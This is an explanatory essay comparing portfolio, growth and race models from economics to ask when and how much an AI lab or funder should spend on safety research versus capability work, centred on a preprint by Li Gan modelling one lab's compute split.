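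The last column also matters when risk tolerance changes. If risk aversion doubles, the young investor has to move half of their savings out of shares, but the retired investor only a quarter.

Bodie and colleagues add that people can often choose how much to work. Someone who can work more or retire later if their investments do badly can afford to take more risk. Young people usually have more of this flexibility, which gives them another reason to hold more shares.

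This changes if wages rise and fall with the stock market. Choi and colleagues tested a correction that subtracts β × H/W from the share, where β measures how strongly lasting changes in wages follow share returns, and found it worked very well. With *a* at 50% and β at 0.5, the young worker in the table should hold 50% in shares, the same as the retired one, so the decline with age disappears. With β at 1, the young worker should hold no shares and buy them later. For the average American household, the correlation is close to zero, so the usual decline makes sense.

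Investors lose fairly little by following a mediocre schedule. Across the 5,103 combinations of assumptions that Choi and colleagues tried, holding a percentage in shares equal to 100 minus one's age cost the equivalent of 2% of lifetime consumption compared with the best possible strategy. Keeping 60% in shares throughout cost 3.75%.

### What would play each part in an AI company

Capability research most naturally corresponds to shares, since it brings in most of the money and creates most of the danger. Safety work would be the bonds, although unlike bonds it makes the other holdings less risky. The company's staff and compute would be its savings. The equivalent of wages is much harder to identify, and the argument for reducing the proportion held in shares over time depends on it.

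They could be the company's future revenue, but that revenue depends heavily on whether its capability research succeeds, so β would be large. If β were 1, the company in the example should start with no capability research and build up to 50%. This is the reverse of the proposed plan and absurd advice for a company that has no revenue until it builds something.

The company's ability to repair its mistakes is a better candidate. While its systems are weak, it can correct most failures afterward by withdrawing or retraining the model. This resembles a young worker's ability to work extra hours. If stronger systems cause harm that is harder to reverse, this ability shrinks, and the company should accept less risk over time.

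A company would have to value its ability to recover from failures it has not yet seen, which is harder than estimating a worker's future wages from a payslip.

The plan could also rest on Merton's 1969 formula alone, without wages. That formula gives a constant share only because the excess return and the variance stay constant. If the variance of capability research doubled as systems grew stronger, the company's best share for it would fall from 50% to 25%. If the excess return also doubled, the share would return to 50%. Stronger systems are likely to be both more dangerous and more profitable, so whether the share rises or falls depends on which grows faster. A company that bears only a small part of the harm would count most of the extra profit but little of the extra danger. Variance is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, as it is in Markowitz's model.

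A planned move from capability to safety work is reasonable if danger grows faster than the gains, or if failures become harder to repair. Both conditions seem plausible to many people who work on AI risk, but they are claims about AI that the finance models cannot establish.

### Safety knowledge takes time to build

An investor who wants less risk can sell shares and buy bonds the same day, but an AI developer cannot buy safety knowledge that nobody has produced yet. If a developer discovers in June that it needs a reliable way to detect deception in its models, and the research takes two years, a bigger budget will not provide the method by July.

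Another difference is that an investor's 50% covers everything they own, while a developer's safety share usually covers one year's spending. Suppose a company spends 100 units a year, with 90 on capability and 10 on safety, and switches to an equal split in the fifth year. Its safety share for that year is 50%, but over the five years it has spent 410 units on capability and 90 on safety, so safety's share of the total is only 18%. The company also still has the powerful models it trained earlier. An investor can remove old risk by selling shares, but the company does not remove the risk from those models by changing what it spends on.

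A company therefore has to pay for research and staff training well before its systems become dangerous, although it cannot do the testing and monitoring in advance.

### Early work and late work

Three works on reducing catastrophic risk address this timing problem. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked when an hour of work does the most good. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

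Ord's main argument for waiting is that people see distant threats less clearly, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who works on AI safety for a decade may therefore find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

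Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a mistaken research direction sooner saves more effort. The benefits of training and better organisation last longer if they start early, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the results of the previous one. Ord was least sure about this last argument because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, but that is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

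Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and recommended concentrating on direction and growth for about a decade, then on specialist research. That decade is over, so even on his original schedule specialist research should be taking a larger share of the effort. A company with a dangerous model due next year also has much less reason to worry about nearsightedness.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do specialist work early even if AI will probably arrive late. If it arrives soon, people will have had less time to work on safety, so each additional unit of work makes more difference. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it. One more unit then raises that chance by an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work the problem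 will receive before the deadline.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of work aimed at the early case, relative to work aimed at the late one, is the product of three ratios:

(relative probability) × (relative usefulness of work done now) × (total work in the late case / total work in the early case)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. The median estimate was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, and the medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. The three numbers multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI seemed less likely.

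The same reasoning works for a company. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model will arrive next year, after 10 researcher-years of relevant work, and an 80% chance that it will arrive later, after 50. Another researcher-year is worth 0.2/10 = 0.02 on the early case and 0.8/50 = 0.016 on the late case, so the company should assign its next researcher to the early case, even though it is less likely.

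This calculation assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that it does, and that the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Increasing the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher until the deadline, and the comparison between early and late AI depends on how much work people have already done on each. With the median estimates, work on late AI was about 50% more valuable than work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

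His colleagues' estimates of the ratio of total work also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 in the first model would make work on late AI about twice as valuable. He acknowledged that the choice of a logarithm matters too, because assuming different diminishing returns could change the answer. Ord accepted the argument and added it to his essay as a major reason for early specialist work.

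### A model of when to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, which concerns philanthropic funders rather than AI companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with human-level abilities across most tasks. In the model, a single funder controls all the money that a community of donors has set aside for AI risk, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

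Each year the funder can spend on safety research or on influence over AI developers, or save the money and earn a return. Research accumulates, but some of it becomes outdated. With Cook's estimates, and *x* as yearly spending on research, the stock R changes at the rate

dR/dt = *x*^0.3 − 0.03R

Doubling spending therefore produces only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much new research. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

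In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The model averages this chance over the possible arrival dates of AGI. It can also include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows the date and can spend quickly.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best average rate for the rest of the decade was about 30% if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. For a hard problem, the rate was about 35% for 2030 but below 10% for the later dates. With more time, a funder facing a hard problem did better by saving until it could afford to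 reach the steep part of the curve.

When a fire alarm let the funder spend 10% of its money in the last six months, the value of the outcome rose by 36%. The best rate of earlier spending also rose, so the alarm did not make it better to wait.

These results depend on about 40 adjustable inputs, many of them guesses. Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five. The model also assumes that spending does not change when AGI arrives. It handles research by outsiders poorly, which the two authors expected to be its biggest weakness. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader objected that spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI and asked whether this counted against the model. The question is fair, but a funder who is unsure of the date may have good reason to keep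 some money for later.

The differences between a funder and a company affect the results more. A funder's unspent money can earn interest, but a company cannot save unused chip time for next year, so the compute it does not use for safety now will usually go to capability research or customers. That choice can bring dangerous systems closer, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model has no effect on when they arrive. A company also controls its own models, so it needs less of the influence that takes up about half of the funder's spending. The 5% to 35% range is a share of a donor's capital and does not indicate what share of its resources a company should spend on safety.

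The case for spending early partly carries over, because a company that rushes to catch up faces diminishing returns. Gan's economic model of a single lab also gives a reason to spend early. Bostrom (2026) reaches a different schedule by asking what would be best for people who already exist, many of whom might benefit from advanced AI if it came soon enough. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

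How much a company could achieve in such a pause depends on how well it can compress research into a short period. Ignoring outdated results, a company that spends one unit a year on safety research for five years produces five units of research. If it saves the whole budget for a six-month pause, it spends at a rate of ten units a year and, using Cook's estimate of 0.3 for the exponent, produces 0.5 × 10^0.3, or about one unit. Cook's 90% range for the exponent ran from 0.1 to 0.6, and even at 0.6 the company produces only about two units during the pause.

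AI systems that do research could improve these numbers, since a company can run thousands of copies at once during a pause. Cook and Corlouer suggest modeling this as higher returns during the fire alarm. If the exponent rose to 1, the company would lose nothing by waiting, provided it could trust the systems and none of the research had to happen in sequence.

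## Economic models of one lab's split between capability and safety

An AI company usually has to take compute for safety research from its customers or its capability research, whereas the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model pays for safety research out of savings. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the company's two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an October 2026 preprint that Gan revised in November. The model covers an assumed 18 months in which AI comes to surpass human scientists, and it gives a schedule for safety work during that period.

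Gan's firmest result is that, for the same loss to customers, safety work early in that period prevents more harm than safety work spread evenly. Plausible changes in the assumptions reverse Gan's answer to who should pay. In several older economic models, society spends more on safety later, as it grows richer. These models differ from Gan's mainly in how quickly extra consumption loses its value and in whether the danger ever ends.

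### A lab with three uses for its compute

In the model, a lab divides its compute among capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), with the shares adding up to one. Total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share is a growing number of chips.

Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the lab has an AI system that can do its programming, and at 1 it has a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, capability grows at the rate

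dF/dt = φ(F) × √(*x*K)

where K is total compute and φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold by the end, because stronger models help with the research. The square root means that a lab that halves its research share still moves at 71% of its former pace. It finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute stayed constant, but a slowed lab reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

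Under these assumptions, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the monthly rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/0.05))

The first ½ represents what a lab learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so every 0.69 units halve the hazard. A lab that keeps its safety share at 5% gains 1.55 units in 18 months, enough to cut the final hazard to about a fifth of what it would be with no safety knowledge.

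The hazard itself has two parts:

hazard per month = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Slowing down exposes a lab to h for more months. It does not add to the danger from k, because the lab still covers the same range of capability, and it gives the lab's safety knowledge more time to grow. Slowing down therefore reduces the total danger only if safety research is productive enough.

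Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, in Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's main model, the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI from which humans do not recover.

A regulator picks the shares that make this chance as small as possible, subject to two limits. The first is a "service budget", which caps customers' losses. Gan values their services at the square root of the compute they get multiplied by the quality of the model. The second is that no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. The lab has no aims of its own in this model, so the results describe what a cautious regulator would want from it. A company that cared about profit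 would probably choose less safety work.

### Borrowed probabilities

At "full speed", the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. It reaches the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Half of the hazard comes from h and half from k, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability gain.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gives 40% for a lab under strict safety rules. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the beginning, and chooses the 0.086 in the knowledge formula to match it. The model's results therefore depend on these judgments and are not independent evidence for them. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the best schedule Gan found would leave the risk at 58% instead of 51%.

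The starting probability affects the comparisons less. Gan also ran the model with a starting probability of 25%, which is closer to some other forecasts, and the best schedule lowered the probability to 13.8%. Changing the starting probability scales all the hazards by the same factor, so the regulator still chooses the same shares.

Another weakness of the preprint is that Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, though Gan takes responsibility for checking the output. Some of the algebra is easy to verify by hand. With the square-root value, cutting customers' share of compute from 45% to *i* reduces their services by a fraction 1 − √(*i*/0.45). A budget of 11.5% for this loss therefore leaves customers with 0.45 × 0.885² = 35.2% of compute. If capability research keeps its 50%, safety gets 14.8%. The results from numerical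 searches are harder to verify, and Gan does not claim that the searches found the best possible schedules.

### Why early safety work is worth more

The 11.5% budget equals about two months of average services. The regulator can spend it evenly or concentrate it in part of the period. In all the schedules below, capability research keeps half of the compute, and the extra safety work uses compute that would otherwise serve customers.

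| Safety share of compute | Services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 0 | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3, then 5% | 11.5% | 52.1% |
| Six stages | 11.5% | 51.1% |
| Twelve stages, from more than a third down to 5% | 11.5% | 51.0% |

Replacing a constant share with a two-stage schedule lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points. Adding ten more stages lowers it by only about one more point, so two stages provide most of the benefit.

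In the formulas, capability reaches 0.3 in about month 12. By then customers have received only about 43% of the services they would get over the 18 months at full speed, because both the compute and the models are still modest, but only about 12% of the full-speed hazard has passed. The gain therefore comes from taking compute from customers in the first year, which reduces their services fairly little and produces knowledge in time for the other 88% of the hazard.

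The result favors doing safety work early, but "early" here means the first two thirds of the period, not just the first few weeks. Even the twelve-stage schedule does not reach its 5% minimum until capability is at 0.5, at about month 15.

Gan also derives a formula for how the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should change over time:

growth rate of *s*/*i* = 2 × (growth rate of safety productivity) − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ × dF/dt

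In this formula, λ is the current hazard and A is all the hazard still ahead, so λ/A measures how fast the remaining hazard is running out. G is the growth of compute, μ × dF/dt is the growth of model quality, and r is the discount rate. If safety productivity stays constant, only 2r raises the ratio, and it is tiny compared with G. The ratio should fall by at least 10.5% a month for as long as the regulator can freely move compute between safety and customers.

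Reversing this schedule would require safety research to become at least 3.16 times as productive over the period. One reason it might is Toby Ord's nearsightedness argument that researchers who work later can see the problem more clearly. In the baseline, knowledge from month one is just as useful against the strongest model as against the first. Only one of the 13 versions of the safety technology that Gan tried could make the ratio rise. In that version, productivity triples and early knowledge loses half of its protective effect by the end.

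The assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute also favors early work, because the lab learns no more from 5% of a large stock of chips than from 5% of a small one. If the part of safety research that uses compute improved with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute would no longer favor early work, but the shrinking danger ahead and the improving models still would.

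The two-stage schedule would be difficult to carry out because it multiplies the safety share by five on the first day and cuts it by four fifths a year later. A lab could reassign chips in a shared pool that fast, but not researchers. Gan's model leaves out staff and hiring delays, so a lab that began expanding at the start of the period would get less than the 52.1%.

### One frontier instead of several projects

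The lab in Gan's model develops a single series of increasingly strong AI systems, and each unit of safety knowledge protects all later systems equally. All of the lab's safety research is therefore shared safety work. A real company also has to do project-specific safety work, most of which cannot start until the product exists. For this reason, the 5% share in the last months does not imply that a company should cut testing just before its most dangerous releases.

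As a rough adjustment, suppose the extra knowledge reduces only half of the hazard, because the other half comes from flaws in particular products that general research does not catch. The constant 14.8% share would then lower the risk from 75% to about 67%, compared with 58% in Gan's model. The twelve-stage schedule would lower it to 65%, compared with 51%. Early work would still be better than a constant share, but by 2.5 percentage points instead of 6.7. The company would also want to keep some of the budget for product testing, which the model cannot represent.

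Gan's model is also no help in choosing among projects, because the lab in it can only go faster or slower. A company with a chatbot, a coding agent and a large model in training could also cancel one of them or move safety staff between them.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, because they get better models later, but it gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability. Gan compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers, at the constant allocation of 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end by 0.11 months and removes 25% more hazard than moving the point from customers.

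The loss from a delay depends on whether the research chips can serve customers once the lab has finished. If all of them can, customers' share jumps to 95% at that point, and every month of delay postpones the jump. If none can, customers' share only returns to 45%, and the loss is much smaller.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Hazard removed | Services lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit lost |
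|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for extra safety work from customers is as good as taking it from capability research when finishing would raise the value of services by 34%. That value grows with the square root of customers' share of compute, so a share of *c* after finishing raises it by √(*c*/0.352) − 1, which equals 34% when *c* = 63.5%. If customers could use more than that share, the compute for extra safety should come from them. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

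At this budget, the choice of source matters less than timing. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the twelve-stage schedule by only 0.002 points when customers can use all the freed chips, and by 0.9 points when they can use none.

The threshold moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Depends on how many freed chips customers can use |
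| Period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Depends on the same thing |
| Service budget of 34.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Value of services follows a fourth root | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value of services follows the ¾ power | 42.9% | Customers |
| Research pace is proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
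| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

A larger budget raises the threshold because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. If the whole budget came from customers' compute, a budget of 69.1% would leave them only 4.3% of the compute. Slowing capability research as well then helps a lot. The best twelve-stage schedule lowers the risk from 30.0% to 21.1% if customers can later use all the freed chips, and to 14.5% if they can use none. Most of the slowdown comes at the beginning, when the models are still fairly safe and the extra time benefits every later stage.

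The threshold is lower when safety research is less productive. If the lab learned nothing from safety research, moving compute to it from capability research would increase the danger, because the lab would spend longer with each risky model. At 16% of the baseline productivity, moving a chip to safety research from either source removes the same amount of hazard.

Gan concludes from the little empirical evidence available that a lab like Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. The paper cites estimates that demand for AI output rises only slightly more than one percent when its price falls by one percent. In the model, this means that extra services lose value even faster than a fourth root implies. These are short-run estimates, and demand may respond more over several years. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its 2026 compute spending is for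 uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use. In the model, when the research share is above about 64%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

### Fixing a share before anyone knows what works

A regulator setting a share by law would not know how well safety research works. Gan tests this with the same 13 versions of the safety technology. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline, or its results transfer poorly to stronger models. In others, the danger continues after the end, or safety work also speeds up capability research.

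For each version, Gan calculates the regret of a given set of constant shares, which is how much higher the risk is under those shares than under the best constant shares for that version. From 11,804 combinations, the regulator then picks the shares whose largest regret across versions is smallest, considering only those that stay within the service budget and meet the deadline in every version.

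If customers can use all the freed chips, the 11.5% budget leads to 50% for capability research and 14.5% for safety. In the ten versions without spillovers, the regret is zero to two decimal places. In these versions, it never exceeded 0.28 points under any of the budgets and assumptions about freed chips that Gan tried.

Much of this follows from how the model works. Without spillovers, customers lose the same amount from safety research whether it succeeds or fails, so the same shares are available to the regulator in every version, and it nearly always wants as much safety as it can get. The comparison also leaves out the 5 to 7 points that a regulator gives up by keeping the share constant over time. Regret can also be low when risk is very high. With safety research at a quarter of its baseline productivity, the chosen shares leave a 96.8% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below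 the 97.9% at full speed, even though the regulator could not have done better with any other constant shares available to it.

Spillovers are a bigger problem. Gan models them by counting each unit of safety compute as also a fifth of a unit of capability research. With the same fixed shares, this raises the risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But customers also get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lose. A regulator that knew about the spillover could put this saving toward more safety work and bring the risk down to about 53%. The regret is therefore 5.4 points, and it reaches 5.9 in a version that combines spillovers with safety research that improves as compute grows.

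In this exercise, learning whether safety work has spillovers would eliminate the largest regret, but learning whether safety work is unproductive would not reduce it. The benefit depends on the regulator putting the savings into safety. A company deciding for itself might take the faster progress instead.

### Richer societies and safer ones

Economists who study growth have asked a similar question about whole societies. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, which appeared in its final form in 2016, begins with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation can do research that will probably raise its consumption by a fraction *g* but has a small chance π of killing everyone. Research is worth the risk as long as roughly

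*g* > π/(1 − π) × (value of a life / consumption)

If research raises consumption by 2% and has a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster, a generation should stop the research once it values a life at more than about 20 times its consumption.

Whether a society eventually stops research depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is below 1, the value of life rises only in proportion to consumption, and research that was worth the risk for poor generations stays worth it for rich ones. If γ is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, until research is no longer worth the risk.

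In Jones's fuller model, scientists work on ideas that either raise consumption or save lives. As technology improves, fewer deaths remain to prevent, but each life is worth more. Let β be the percentage by which the death rate falls when people buy 1% more life-saving goods. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life rises faster than preventable deaths decline, and society should move an ever larger share of its scientists into safety. If γ is smaller, society should shift scientists toward raising consumption.

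Jones puts β between 0.1 and 0.3, so a γ of about 1.3 is enough for safety to take priority in the model. Many studies find higher values of γ, though some suggest values below 1. The share of American research spending that went to health rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, as the model predicts for a high γ. Jones admits that health research may have followed rising health spending, which could have other causes.

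Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the idea to existential risk in 2020. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, he credits *Life and Growth* as the basis for his own work. Scientists in his model either raise consumption or add to a stock of safety technology. They also shift towards safety as society gets richer, if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation is dangerous if risky technology already exists. Faster growth sooner brings protective technology and makes society rich enough to pay for safety. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) also argue that a fast-growing society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, so faster growth can reduce the total risk even if it temporarily raises the risk per year. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and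 growth* objected that this argument probably fails if the temporary peak in risk is high enough. This is a serious worry for AI, since a society that does not survive the peak never becomes rich enough to pay for safety.

Gan's h and k come from the distinction Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw between the risk of being at a level of technology and the risk of moving to the next. They treat technology as a single quantity, so their model covers how fast to advance but not how much compute to give safety. Slowing down looks better in Gan's model because a slower lab can keep building safety knowledge while it delays capability gains.

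In a later paper, published in 2024, Jones addressed AI directly, asking how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. He found that they might accept a fairly large one if AI also helped them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay extending that model, points out that economies can grow without advanced AI too, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

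Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given. The best share of income to spend on safety, *m*, satisfies

*m*/(1 − *m*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk of extinction) × (value of life / consumption)

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average yearly consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

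With Jones's preferred assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower it from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in about a third of them, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

Optimal safety spending can fall as safety work becomes more effective. In one set of calculations, Jones varied the share of avoidable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. Optimal spending was 7.2% of GDP when that share was 20%, 15.8% when it was 50% and 12.5% when it was 80%. Spending is lowest at 20% because the money achieves too little, and it falls between 50% and 80% because a smaller amount is enough. A company that discovers a much better alignment method could likewise need less safety compute.

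Jones's percentages are shares of a country's income, so they cannot be compared with Gan's shares of one lab's compute. Jones's calculation also has only one period, so it cannot be used to determine whether spending should rise or fall before the danger arrives. The best yearly share is lower when the risk is further away, falling from 16.9% for a risk five years away to 10.2% for one 20 years away, because society has more years in which to spend.

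### Early or late

Gan's schedule gives safety less compute relative to customers as time passes, while *Life and Growth* can give safety an ever larger share of scientists. Much of the difference comes from γ, which measures how quickly people tire of additional consumption. Gan's square root is equivalent to a γ of ½, and at that value scientists in Jones's model would also move away from safety. The evidence Gan cites on demand for AI puts γ close to 1, which is still too low for Jones's scientists to move into safety. But γ for AI services may differ from γ for consumption as a whole, because people could tire of additional chatbot answers much sooner or much later than they tire of additional income.

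If γ were exactly 1, growth in compute and model quality would no longer make customers' share more valuable over time. Gan's lab would still have a reason to spend on safety early, because the danger ends after 18 months and there is less left to prevent each month. In the growth models, people can keep dying from accidents, disease or new technologies for as long as society lasts, so safety knowledge always remains useful. Letting the danger continue past the 18 months in Gan's model slowed the shift away from safety but did not reverse it, as long as safety research did not become more productive.

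The time scales also differ greatly. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI think in decades. Gan's whole period would hardly be visible on those graphs. A society could spend a rising share of its income on safety over a century, and during one especially dangerous year and a half of that century, an AI lab could still be right to do its safety research early.

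In Gan's two-stage schedule, the compute given to safety grows from about 0.26 units to 0.40, even though its share falls from 25.8% to 5%, because total compute grows from one unit to eight. In between, safety compute rises to about one unit before the cut in month 12.

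## Models of competition and of bargaining inside a lab

Gan's model of a single lab includes competitors only as a deadline, but real competitors also react. If one company moves compute from capability research to safety, its rivals may speed up to overtake it, or slow down because they have less to fear. Researchers usually model AI races by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own choice.

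### Cutting safety to win

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report published as a journal article in 2016. In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

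A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. These effects balance at

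*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this is above 1. The formulas in the report also cover teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

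More teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster in this model, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes less care when the second team is close behind. However, more teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. When μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

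In all of these equilibria, the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose full safety, so the extra risk the teams take does not change who wins. A planner could require full safety from all of them, but no team would choose it alone if that meant losing to a rival.

### Dividing a fixed budget between speed and safety

Safety in that model is a level of caution that doesn't draw on a limited budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a limited stock of resources, which it divides once between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival. The first firm to reach AGI gets the prize, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

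If more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical value, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

An invented example shows why a firm would stay in a dangerous race to build AGI. Suppose four firms are equally likely to win, the prize is worth 100, and there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100. A firm in the race has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. If it leaves and the risk stays the same, its expected payoff is −40. It therefore stays in, even though all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. Leaving would make sense only if it brought the risk below 25%.

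*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result using real options theory. Because a catastrophe would hurt both rivals, the harm cancels out when each decides whether to move first.

A planner in charge of the whole industry would have no reason to spend on speed just to beat another firm. Short of taking over the industry, a government could encourage mergers, regulate resources or enforce commitments. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, when one firm credibly commits to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Companies would then have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A cautious public AI project could also lead firms to slow down, even though it adds another competitor.

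In Dziuda's model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, since firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if it is above that number. Restricting compute therefore does not always improve safety, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

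Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more reduces the recklessness. The most reckless player determines which activity levels can be an equilibrium, so persuading the others to value the prize less would not help. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early because they want an advantage, or too late because they want to learn from a rival's experience. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

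### Buying compute for performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose how much compute to buy as well as how to divide it. Each developer uses an amount X_p for performance and X_s for safety, which produce

performance: *p* = B × X_p^β

safety: *s* = A × X_s^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of safety. A, B, α and β describe how productive the compute is, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

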